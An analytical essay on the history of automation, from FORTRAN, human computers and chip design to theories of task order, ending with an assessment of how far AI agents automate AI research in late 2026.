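Five trades and a telephone company are a small, nonrandom sample. Historians study automation where good records exist. The bottle blowers' and printers' unions published their proceedings and counted machines every year, and AT&T kept an archive. Workers without a union or a large employer left much less evidence. Barnett chose trades because machines had displaced their skilled workers or threatened to, so his book leaves out machines that did neither.

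Barnett's chapters still mention some machines that stalled. In 1873 an inventor named Atterbury patented a way to press and then blow glass, but apparently nobody used it commercially. Philip Arbogast patented a better version in 1881, and it saw little use on ordinary jars until 1893. Barnett would have had no reason to mention either patent if later machines had not succeeded. The automatic elevator is a milder example. It dates from 1900, but the public took about fifty years to get used to it.

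Leaving out failures makes automation look faster than it was. Suppose seven inventors each set out to automate a trade, and five succeed after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 years. The other two have still not succeeded after 80 years. A historian who studies only the successes finds a median of 20 years. Including the two unfinished attempts raises the median to 40 years.

*Mechanization Takes Command* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) digitised a US government study from the 1890s that compared hand and machine methods across many products. It found that workers using machines could do a given task six or seven times as often in the same time, so the gains in weaving and bottle making were not unusual. But the government's investigators needed a working machine process to compare with the hand process, so their sample also leaves out machines that never worked.

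The patents that Liu and colleagues use include inventions that failed in the market. Their data do not show which firms adopted a technology, so a patent counts towards a job's exposure even if no employer ever bought the machine.

Memory also distorts the record. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, borrows the idea of "shifting baselines" from conservation, where each generation takes the state of nature it grew up with as normal. He suggests that people forget lost jobs in the same way, and names laundresses, meter readers and bus conductors among those that few now remember. Sudden changes such as the arrival of sound film are more memorable, so popular accounts probably include too many of them. Forgetting slow declines makes the spread of machines look too abrupt, just as leaving out failures makes their development look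 too quick.

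## What happened when engineering work was automated before?

Calculating, programming and chip design are closer to AI research than weaving or glass blowing, because engineers used the results to build better machines. Software took over parts of all three, and some of that software spread far faster than dial telephones had. The number of programmers and engineers still grew. None of this led to runaway progress, but people were still doing part of the work throughout.

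### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, often for an observatory or a ballistics range. The Langley laboratory in Virginia was the main research centre of NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). Its engineers did their own calculations until the 1930s. In 1935 the laboratory set up a pool of five women to do them instead, and by 1946 it had trained about 400 (McLennan and Gainer, 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*).

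During a wind tunnel test, a camera photographed tubes of liquid that registered the air pressure. Most of the computers' work was reading the liquid levels off the film, running the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotting the results on graph paper. Engineers used the plots to design the next test. According to a 1942 report, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. They also cost less to employ. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year and a junior engineer $2,600, although many of the women had the same qualifications as men whom Langley hired as engineers.

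Langley had therefore made calculation a separate job twelve years before it acquired a machine to do it. The Bell Electronic Computer, which arrived in 1947, read data from punched tape and solved equations for air flow near the speed of sound. It did the second part of the work, but people still had to put the test data on tape and write the programs. A group of human computers led by Sara Bullock became responsible for the programming.

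Other human computers also became programmers. Dorothy Vaughan, who managed Langley's segregated unit of Black women computers, joined the division that ran the electronic machines and became an expert programmer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. Holland writes for History.com that most of the male engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California distrusted the new machines and dismissed programming as women's work, so the women became the laboratory's first programmers.

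These women seem to have fared better than telephone operators did after a cutover. Most Langley computers had a degree and already understood the calculations the machine had to perform, and the space programme kept their employer growing. But the published accounts mostly cover women who stayed and did well, and don't show what share of the women became programmers or how many left.

The change took more than twenty years at Langley. The laboratory hired Christine Darden as a computer in 1967, two decades after the Bell machine arrived, although by then the job included programming. Darden spent five years computing and programming without a promotion, then became an engineer researching sonic booms. Vaughan's old unit had closed in 1958, but that is weak evidence about automation because NASA replaced NACA that year and ended segregated offices.

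Once machines did the arithmetic, programming them was the slow part. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) reports that by the mid-1950s, preparing a problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer. Planning, writing and debugging the program usually took more than 90% of the elapsed time.

### FORTRAN

Before 1954, nearly all programmers wrote in the machine's own numerical code or in assembly language, which replaces the numbers with short names. Either way, they spelled out every step the machine took. A compiler is a program that does this for them by translating code written in something like ordinary algebra into machine instructions.

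*Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of notes from a summer course at MIT, divides the work of solving a problem on a computer into eight steps: analysing the problem, planning, coding, typing, trying the program, debugging, running it and analysing the results. It describes coding, typing and debugging as essentially routine work that a computer could take over.

Most programmers disagreed, at least about coding. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that they saw their work as a creative art, and that experience had convinced them no machine could do it efficiently. They had good reason to think so, because earlier "automatic programming" systems made programs run five to ten times slower. Matching handwritten code would be even harder on IBM's new 704 computer. It did decimal arithmetic in hardware,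 and on older machines that arithmetic had taken up most of the running time and hidden the inefficiency of other code. Backus thought that few people would use FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

The possible savings were large. At a typical computer centre, programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. If programmers and machine cost the same and debugging took half the machine's time, writing and fixing programs accounted for three quarters of their combined cost.

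Backus proposed the project in late 1953. For two years his group told people that it would be finished in about six months. IBM released it in April 1957, after some 18 person-years of work. (HOPL, an online history of programming languages, reprints a contemporary estimate of 25.)

The translator first turned each formula into instructions and removed repeated calculations. Next it worked out efficient ways to step through loops and tables of numbers. It then simulated the program to estimate which parts would run most often, and used the estimates to decide what to keep in the 704's three index registers, the fast storage that held positions in a table. The resulting code was sometimes so unlike the original that the team suspected an error, until they studied it and found that it was correct.

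In one early test of FORTRAN, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The translator turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer found and fixed the only mistake, and thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The FORTRAN team chose this example, which was flattering because one statement produced only seven instructions on average, according to Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*. The translated programs were about as long and as fast as handwritten ones. A contract programming firm that kept careful records found that each finished instruction cost about a quarter as much as a handwritten one.

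Computer centres adopted FORTRAN very quickly. For *Present Status of FORTRAN*, an internal memo written five months after the release, Backus (1957) collected reports from 35 centres with a 704. Nine lacked a piece of hardware that FORTRAN needed, and three did work it was not meant for. Of the other 23, about a third already used it for at least half of their programs. By November 1958, about 60 centres could run FORTRAN, and it produced more than half of their new machine instructions.

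Hand coding lasted longest in the few very large, complicated programs, such as those for nuclear reactors, which used most of the machine time at their computing centres. FORTRAN therefore accounted for a larger share of programs than of computing time. Programs that relied on many older routines also stayed in assembly language until 1958, when FORTRAN II made it easy to combine new code with old.

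Debugging did not go away either. In 1954 Backus's group predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a prediction Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. The translator at first reported a missing bracket as a "nonzero level reduction". Typing lasted even longer, although the MIT notes had classed it with coding as routine. In 1970 the United States still had about 300,000 keypunch operators, who typed data and programs onto cards.

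George Ryckman, who supervised the computers at General Motors' research laboratories, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of between 5 and 10. But when he included the computer time for translating and testing, he found that the cost of a typical programming job fell by a factor of only 2.5.

The two figures are consistent if hand effort made up about two-thirds of the original cost. Cutting that part to a tenth leaves about 7% of the original total, and the other third is unchanged, so the new cost is 40% of the old one, a 2.5-fold reduction. Even free programming would have cut the total only to a third of the original.

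These comparisons soon stopped meaning much, Ryckman added, because programs grew larger and more complex.

### Why the number of programmers grew

The Computer Boys, a website on the history of programming, puts the number of US programmers at zero in 1945 and at least 100,000 in 1967, when observers thought the country needed 50,000 more immediately. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a Bureau of Labor Statistics report, gives a count of 176,000 for 1970 and projects 250,000 for 1980. It forecasts slower growth, partly because easier languages and ready-made programs would do some of the work.

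These counts are all rough, though the direction over the whole period is not in doubt. The Bureau began regular tracking only in 1972, and The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* notes that many people who programmed did not call themselves programmers. *Enumerating full-time programmers* independently estimates 180,000 for 1973, hardly more than the Bureau's figure for three years earlier and well below other reports of the time.

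As in weaving, jobs grew because demand rose faster than output per worker. FORTRAN added to the demand by making smaller problems worth putting on a computer and letting engineers write their own programs. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, and other groups there took training classes. Ryckman estimated that the company's computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have under the old system.

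Better hardware probably mattered more. The Vanguard satellite project of the late 1950s needed part of one 704. According to Bemer, in a *Trip Report* from a NATO conference on software engineering, Apollo 11 needed six much larger machines, and at its peak IBM had 300 programmers in Houston, most of them writing in FORTRAN. In a passage quoted in Kansas State University's *The Growth of Computing*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the machines for programmers' trouble: "now we have gigantic computers, programming has become an equally gigantic problem".

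Automating coding also created programming work, because someone had to write the translators. According to the contemporary account in HOPL, IBM employed more than 120 programmers on such systems in one department.

### Chip design

In the early 1970s, engineers still drew many chips by hand, down to the shape of each transistor and wire. Drawing programs came first, and made the shapes easy to store, copy and correct. During the 1980s, software placed the components and routed the wires between them in a growing share of designs. From the late 1980s, engineers could describe in text what a circuit should do and have a program generate the logic gates, much as a compiler generates instructions. Engineers still laid out circuits by hand where speed or space mattered most, just as programmers had kept writing very large programs in assembly language.

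Checking chip designs was the hardest part to automate. Programs could simulate a design or compare two versions of it, but engineers still had to decide what to test and work out why a test had failed. Better tools for generating logic added to this work because they led to larger chips, which have many more possible situations to check.

From 2001, the semiconductor industry tried to measure the value of the tools by including a model of design cost in its joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that the chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design that year, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in tools and methods since 1993. On those figures, designers became about 23 times as productive in eight years, an average increase of 48% a year.

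That estimate needs some caution. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a report from a design conference, describes growing dissatisfaction with the chart that ITRS published from its cost model, because the chart relied on one company's inputs and a single design. The working group behind the model also wanted more spending on design tools, so a large figure supported its case. And nobody would have paid $342 million to design a chip for an organiser in 2001. Without the tools, companies would have designed simpler chips, so the $327 million was not an actual saving.

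Design remained a problem for the industry despite these gains. ITRS warned in 2001 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to make good use of them. ITRS (2003) called the cost of design the greatest threat to the roadmap's continuation. The 2009 edition put the cost of designing the hardware at $15.7 million, close to the 2001 figure, and reported a sharp rise in the number of people checking designs. Companies had evidently used most of the productivity gain to design more complicated chips.

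| Work | Pace | Order | New bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation at Langley | more than 20 years from the first machine (1947) | arithmetic first, while people prepared the data and wrote programs | programming |
| Coding for the IBM 704 | 19 months from release to over half of new instructions | coding ordinary programs, then very large ones | debugging, and planning larger programs |
| Chip design | decades, one stage at a time | drawing, placing and routing, generating logic, then part of the checking | checking |

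### Why FORTRAN spread faster than the dial

Bell took about 17 years from its first dial exchange to put half of its telephones on dial service. FORTRAN took 19 months to account for half of new instructions. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because Bell's figure covers every telephone in use while FORTRAN's leaves out programs written earlier. Even after adjusting for that, Bell's transition would probably still have taken more than five times as long.

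Part of the reason is that FORTRAN ran on computers that customers had already installed, and a copy cost almost nothing to make. An automatic exchange needed switches, new telephones and sometimes a new building in every town. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus describes how one early copy, a box of about 2,000 unlabelled cards, reached a Westinghouse laboratory without instructions. The staff guessed what it was, fed it into their 704 and had a test program working within a few runs. Most of the centres that could not use FORTRAN in 1957 would have had to buy hardware first.

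A computer centre could also convert one program at a time, because the translator produced ordinary machine instructions that ran alongside handwritten programs without any change. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the cost of a mismatch was close to zero. A telephone company, by contrast, had to change a town's dials, numbers, directories and switches on the same night.

The saving also depended little on the size of the site. A small town saved too little on operators to pay for a switch, but cutting a three-day job to four hours was worthwhile at any computer centre. The new method saved time for the same people who had to learn it, and they could begin after a one-day course.

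FORTRAN also had an unusually easy market. Its developers had only about 60 centres to convince, the centres used the same model of computer, and their users' association recommended the language. Some programmers resisted anyway. JAN Lee, who chaired the session at which Backus told the Westinghouse story, admitted that he was still resisting such languages in 1959.

Where new hardware was necessary, adoption was slow even in computing. Langley used human computers alongside electronic machines for two decades. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that personal computers, like electric lighting, took about 30 years to reach half of households. Chip designers adopted software more slowly than programmers adopted FORTRAN, probably because the stages of chip design depended on one another. For a program to place components automatically,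 engineers had to build their circuits from standard blocks, which changed how they worked at every earlier stage.

### Did better tools cause runaway progress?

Compilers and chip design software helped improve the machines they ran on. If that feedback had been strong enough, each generation of computers should have arrived sooner than the one before, because its designers had better tools.

FORTRAN did feed back into computing research. The early uses that Backus listed in 1958 included a simulation of part of a proposed computer, a chess program and a program for proving geometry theorems. The last two were among the first projects in artificial intelligence. The geometry program needed about 16,000 machine instructions, which its writers expected to generate with between 3,000 and 4,800 FORTRAN statements. Some of those involved felt that writing such programs by hand would have been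 virtually impossible. Backus also expected that as machines became better at tasks that seem to require thought, they would become better at programming.

But chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, rather than faster and faster, while the effort spent improving them grew. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) puts the number of US engineers at 688,000 in 1960 and 1.92 million in 2000, a rise from about 1.1% to 1.5% of all workers.

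One can read these cases as evidence that the feedback from automating engineering work is modest. Each tool sped up one part of the work, and the remaining parts soon limited the overall speed. At General Motors, coding became 5 to 10 times easier, but the cost of programming jobs fell only by a factor of 2.5. Projects also grew, so the gains went into keeping up. Chip designers became 23 times as productive by the industry's own estimate and still fell behind what the factories could make. Anyone who expects AI research to speed up greatly once its coding is automated has to explain why the result would be different.

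The reply is that none of these tools removed people from the loop. FORTRAN could translate a formula but could not suggest a better compiler, and a program that routes wires has no ideas about what the next chip should do. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, makes a similar point about social science. Statistical packages, online data collection and text analysis each took over some execution and left the reasoning to researchers, whereas AI agents can carry a project from one stage to the next. (Zhang still thinks that they struggle with original theory.)

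As in the ten-step project, people limit the pace until machines do every step. No historical case came near that point, since people still planned, debugged and checked. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion once AI does all of the research would also have predicted steady progress from 1957 to 2000, so that progress is little evidence against their view. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that partial automation is enough to cause an explosion.

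As engineering tasks were automated, people kept getting new work. Larger programs needed more debugging and larger chips needed more checking, so automating the tasks that existed in 1957 would not have automated all the work that existed in 1977. This matters less if an AI system can also take on new tasks as they appear, which no compiler could do.

Hardware and manufacturing also limited how fast computers improved. Ryckman recalled that the 704 broke down too often to finish some of the largest programs, however quickly people wrote them. A new chip design still took weeks to manufacture. If software could have replaced every programmer and chip designer of the time, computers would have improved faster, but only as fast as companies could build and run the machines.

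## Do machines take simple tasks first and complex ones last?

The history of telephone calls suggests that machines take simple tasks first, since they started with local calls and finished with collect calls. But Bell converted its largest and most complicated cities before its small towns, and FORTRAN took over much of the coding before any machine took over the typing. These cases are easier to reconcile if "simple" means easy for a machine compared with a person. By that definition, a task that is hard for people may be a better one to automate than a task they find easy.

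### The cost rule

An employer who cares only about cost gives a task to a machine when the machine does more of it per dollar. Suppose a machine completes m units of the task an hour and costs r an hour, while a person completes h units and earns w. The machine is cheaper if m/r is greater than h/w, which is the same as:

m/h > r/w

The left side is the machine's speed relative to a person's, and the right side is its price relative to the wage. Economists have used versions of this rule for decades. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses one to study automation's part in American economic growth.

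If the wage is $30 and a machine hour costs $6, the threshold is 0.2, so the machine is worth using once it works more than a fifth as fast as a person. The table applies this calculation to three tasks.

| Task | Machine's speed relative to a person's | Machine cost of one hour of a person's output | Wait if the ratio doubles yearly | Wait if it doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $12 | none | none |
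| B | 0.15 | $40 | 5 months | 4 years |
| C | 0.02 | $300 | 3.3 years | 33 years |

Task C needs a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 doublings, in both columns. Each doubling takes one year in the first column and ten years in the second. Task A's ratio is 25 times task C's, so the two tasks cross the threshold 4.6 doublings apart, which is 4.6 years in the first column and 46 in the second. The wage and the machine's price don't affect this gap. A one-off rise in wages, for example, brings every task's date forward by the same amount.

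The gap between the first task and the last therefore depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty and how quickly machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, capital's productivity in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. At 3 points a year, the ratio of capital's productivity to labour's doubles about every 23 years, and task C would take 77 years.

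The rule leaves out the one-off cost of converting. If converting task A to the machine costs $36,000 and saves $18 for each hour of human work, the employer recovers the money after 2,000 hours. That takes about five weeks in an office with 20,000 hours of this work a year, and ten years in an office with 200. The rule also treats each task separately, although a telephone company could not change its switches without changing its customers' telephones.

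### Routine tasks

We can't use the rule to make predictions until we know which tasks have high ratios. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) made the most influential suggestion. It calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them down.

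A routine task in this sense can be very complicated. Jacquard's loom of 1801 wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, and one surviving program for a silk portrait of Jacquard uses more than 10,000 cards. Driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque are easy for most adults, but in 2003 nobody could write out the rules for either.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea on American jobs, using government ratings of what each occupation required. They scored each kind of task on a scale that set the average job in 1960 at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, as people moved between occupations, routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Analytical work rose by 6.8 points, and managing and communicating with people rose by 11.5. Routine work was still increasing in the 1960s, before most employers had computers.

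They also found that industries with more routine work in 1960 used computers more in 1997. However, the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation among 140 industries, so it was a poor predictor of any particular industry's computer use.

Autor and colleagues include telephone operators among their examples of workers whom computers replaced, and the order in which calls were automated fits their account. Local calls, which required only a number and a connection, were automated before collect calls, which required somebody to understand an answer. But engineers could also make a task routine, as they did by having callers dial. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's more general observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A forecaster who studies a task only as people currently do it will therefore miss some of the ways to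 automate it.

The definition also assumes that somebody writes the rules, but a system that learns from examples does not need them. Autor and colleagues knew that such software was under development, but it had played little part in the period they studied. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, although nobody has written down the rules for that task either.

### The hand and machine labour study

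The broadest historical test of task order comes from the 1890s government study that compared hand and machine methods. Congress ordered it in 1894, partly because the people who remembered the old methods were dying. Agents of the Department of Labor visited factories with the most advanced machinery and listed each step in making 626 manufactured products, recording the workers, the time taken and the source of power. They then looked for someone who made each product by hand. About a quarter of the hand records came from workshops near the factories. For most of the others, the agents found people who had once done the work, and one record went back to 1813. They matched the steps of the two methods wherever they could.

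One comparison in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) covers the production of 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. A shoemaker needed 72 steps and a factory needed 173, of which 80 used steam power. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and spent 54 minutes carving a pair of wooden forms to shape the shoes. The factory bought standard forms from a supplier and used them for thousands of pairs. It didn't need a machine to fit each customer's feet because it sold shoes in standard sizes.

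The study filled almost 1,600 pages, and Carroll Wright, the commissioner in charge, thought calculating totals from it was impossible. Once the data were digitized, Atack and colleagues could compare 4,405 matched steps. The factories used steam or water power in 55% of those steps.

To identify those steps, they took the main verb from each step's description and gave the list to a team member who knew the history of technology. Without looking at the study, this expert sorted the verbs by whether any machine of the time could have done such work. The most common feasible verbs were cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying. The infeasible verbs included making, putting, overseeing, finishing and marking, which described work that required judgement or varied from case to case. About 82% of the steps had feasible verbs. Only 220 of the powered steps had infeasible ones, which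 implies that factories had mechanised about 61% of the feasible steps and 28% of the rest.

This supports the idea that repetitive tasks are mechanised first, with some reservations. The expert knew which machines inventors had eventually built, so the sorting relied partly on hindsight. The data also cover only the 1890s, so they do not show the order in which factories mechanised the steps. Even the most modern factories did 39% of the feasible steps without power, so a machine's existence was a weak predictor of whether a given factory used it.

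Workers' skill barely predicted which steps factories later powered. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, classified the workers by occupation. In the hand workshops, skilled manual workers had done 44% of the steps that factories later powered and 42% of the steps that factories left unpowered.

Wright believed that the work still done by hand in factories was mostly "simple and unimportant", which is nearly the opposite of the usual expectation that machines take over complex tasks last. Atack and colleagues disagree that it was unimportant, since powered machinery explains only a quarter to a third of the time factories saved. Wright seems to have been partly right about "simple", because the list of unlikely verbs includes putting and marking, which almost anyone could do, as well as overseeing, which takes experience.

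Mechanization did not closely follow the craftsman's list of tasks either. Steam power was most common (76%) in factory steps that merged several hand steps. Among factory steps with a hand equivalent, it was least common (44%) in those that matched a single hand step. A heavy sewing machine patented in 1893, for example, joined two parts of a shoe's sole in a single operation that had taken a shoemaker two. A third of all factory steps had no equivalent in the workshop, so a list of the shoemaker's tasks ranked from simple to complex would have left them out. About a fifth of these new steps consisted of supervising workers or inspecting products.

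Factories also simplified work by dividing it up, whether or not they then mechanised it. In the steps that stayed unpowered, the share done by skilled manual workers fell from 42% to 18%. Mechanisation accounts for only about 16% of the overall shift to less skilled workers, and division of labour for much more.

### Tasks that are easy for people

In 1988 the robotics developer Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Brynjolfsson goes further in *The Turing Trap* (2022), arguing that engineers often find it easier to build a machine that exceeds people at something new than one that matches them at everyday tasks.

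Evidence from office and engineering work mostly supports Moravec's claim. Electronic machines at the Langley laboratory took over the arithmetic while people still prepared the data. Bell's computers calculated telephone charges at least a decade before a machine could handle a spoken "yes" or "no". Keypunch operators were still reading programs and typing them onto cards long after FORTRAN's release.

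Factory work fits Moravec's observation less well, because machines took over movement there very early. The power loom threw a shuttle faster than any weaver could, but it worked in a fixed place with the threads held in position, and people still had to notice and mend broken threads. The observation seems to apply more to seeing and handling things in unpredictable surroundings than to physical work in general.

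In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, measured as the number of floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes one operation, but they suggest that the brain, which did not evolve for arithmetic, uses the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless because a large part of the brain works on it, but it takes computers a lot of computation too.

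In their model, an advancing frontier marks the most demanding task that machines can do at a given time. What happens to the last tasks depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty:

- If difficulty is bounded, perhaps because the brain's own computing power is finite, the frontier eventually passes the hardest task. If that task needs 1,000 times as much computation as today's frontier allows, and the frontier doubles every year, automation is complete in about ten years.
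- If difficulty is unbounded, some tasks always remain. Suppose machines take over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year. Then 35% are left after ten years, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30, but the share never reaches zero.

Nobody knows which case is true, and the two can look alike for years. Korinek and Suh note that people might also keep some tasks, such as those of priests and judges, because society prefers a person to do them.

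Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, collects rough estimates that handling objects or finding a way around in real time takes between a hundred and ten million times as much computation as reasoning in text. In a worked example that uses the top of this range, machines can take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, if the supply of computation grows by about 22% a year. The arithmetic is the same as in the cost rule. A ten-million-fold difference is about 23 doublings, and at 22% growth each takes three and a half years, which gives a gap of about 80 years. Korinek and Suh report that the computation used in leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that speed the gap would be under 12 years, so its length depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

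This account has two weaknesses as a predictor. It explains little about most older machines, because a steam-powered sewing machine, for example, hardly computes anything. It is also difficult to apply in advance, because engineers usually learn how much computation a task needs only when they have a machine that does it, and better algorithms then reduce the amount needed.

### Expensive labour and easy checking

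To measure automation's contribution to growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know which tasks machines take over. They assume that, at any given time, these are tasks with above-average labour costs. This assumption needs outside evidence because their calculation does not test it.

The cost rule gives some reason to expect machines to take over slower tasks first. If a machine does two tasks equally well, the one that people do more slowly has the higher ratio of human to machine cost. Atack and colleagues found a consistent pattern in the 1890s data. Among steps in making the same product, factories had cut time more on those that took longest by hand. But the time saved is calculated from hand time, so errors in recording hand time would produce part of the pattern.

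The evidence from telephone switching is mixed. Large cities, where local service probably took the most labour per subscriber, converted first, but the most time-consuming types of call stayed with operators longest. At Langley, machines took over the work of the human computers, whose labour was cheaper than the engineers'. Expensive labour makes a machine more attractive once it can do the work, but does not make the work easier to automate.

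Tasks may also be automated early when their results are easy to check. Brynjolfsson makes the related point that managers like to automate a known task because they can easily measure the improvement. Easy checking should matter more for systems that learn by trial and error, since they need a score for each attempt.

The older record does not settle whether machines take over easily checked tasks first. Callers could notice a wrong number as quickly as a misheard "yes", but machines began connecting calls almost a century before they began recognizing a spoken "yes". There is better evidence that people tend to keep the work of checking. Factories in the 1890s added inspectors, and people continued to debug programs and check chip designs.

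### Why calls and cities went in opposite directions

Difficulty usually slows both the machine and the person, and the cost rule depends on which it slows more. Suppose a machine connects local calls in a small town at 0.15 of an operator's speed, just below the threshold of 0.2. In a large city, the extra exchanges halve the operator's speed but slow the machine by only a tenth. The machine's relative speed rises to 0.27, so the city converts first. A collect call might also halve the operator's speed, but it slows a machine that cannot understand speech to perhaps a hundredth of its former speed or less. The machine's relative speed then falls to 0.003 or less, so operators continue to handle collect calls.

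The same reasoning explains why small towns led before 1920, when size still hurt the early equipment more than it hurt the operators.

The table compares three of the accounts with five cases in which the order of automation is fairly clear. It omits the ease-of-checking account because that account does not predict a definite order in most of these cases.

| Observed order | Explicit rules first | Least computation first | Expensive labour first |
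|---|---|---|---|
| Local calls before collect calls | yes | yes | no |
| Large cities before small towns, after 1920 | no prediction | no | yes |
| Arithmetic before preparing data, at Langley | yes | yes | no |
| Coding before typing cards | only in hindsight | yes | yes |
| Cutting and sewing before overseeing | yes | no prediction | no |

The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks has the best record for machines that people had to design or program step by step. The last row counts for more than the others because it rests on thousands of factory steps, while each of the others is a single case. The distinction's main fault is that people are bad at judging in advance which tasks are routine. In 1954 typing looked routine, but it turned out to depend on reading other people's handwriting.

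For machines that learn, the computing account is a better starting point because it does not require anyone to know the rules. But there is far less historical evidence for it, and nobody has measured the computation that most human tasks would need. A forecaster can use it to guess that reasoning in text will be automated before manual work, but it is little help in ranking the tasks within a desk job.

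## How much of AI research is automated in late 2026?

Theories about which tasks are automated first do little to rank the tasks within a desk job, which AI research mostly is, but there is direct evidence about AI research itself. By late 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using a computer much as a person would) write much of the code at the leading AI companies and run many of the experiments. On tasks with a numerical measure of success, they often match or beat skilled people. They are much weaker at choosing what to investigate and interpreting results, and no company has handed the whole research process over to them.

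The table splits the work into five stages. They roughly follow the sequence Chan and colleagues describe, except that improving a measurable result has its own row because agents do it much better than the surrounding work.

| Stage | AI alone | AI under supervision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | self-contained tasks of up to about 27 hours, half the time | a large share of new code | deciding what the program should do |
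| Running and debugging experiments | some troubleshooting | longer experiments and the technical work around them | planning, watching the largest training runs |
| Improving a measurable result | matching or beating skilled people on many test tasks | long searches that people set up | choosing the measure, checking that a gain is real |
| Choosing what to try | suggesting ideas | predicting which idea will score better | setting the direction |
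| Judging what a result means | charts and summaries | draft analyses | picking out what matters, deciding whether to believe it |

### Writing code

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Early in 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that AI generated half of Google's new code. They also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

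Those figures measure how much code AI writes, not how much time it saves. Chan and colleagues warn that good results on coding tests may not lead to equal gains at work, where people have to fit the tool into existing projects. They add that researchers who instruct agents without following what the agents do could lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors.

### How long a task can AI finish?

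METR usually measures these abilities by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, has the model attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the expert's time. The time horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%.

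In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold gain in a year. In March 2025 it had been about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes between four and five doublings, or a little over four months each on average, so the recent pace looks faster than that of the whole period. (The set of tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough.)

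A model that succeeds at a task half the time can still be very useful if its work is easy to check. If each attempt were independent, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance is lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also don't help if nobody can tell which one succeeded.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a company can leave a model alone in an employee's job for three days. In a January note on the horizon's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its set at the time were self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most human projects that last months need collaboration.

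Company data suggest that the gap between test and workplace is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard that gives shorter times. The horizons that forecasters inferred from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a test horizon of ten hours would correspond to 18 minutes at work. Some of the gap may come from Naam's use of scores converted from a general index of AI ability instead of METR's own measurements. But that alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 33, and the messier tasks of the workplace are a likely reason for the rest.

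### Running experiments and improving a score

OpenAI has sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August 2026 researchers used agents more across these phases and gave them longer and more complex tasks. Agents also took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, which staff now ask for help less often. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

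People probably guard the largest training runs more closely than any other part of this stage, because a wrong guess can waste a great deal of computing time. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring these runs takes rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that early in 2026 there was little evidence on how well AI could help.

Agents do best when the goal is to improve a measured result. In tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something faster or more accurate. People wrote those tasks and decided how to score them.

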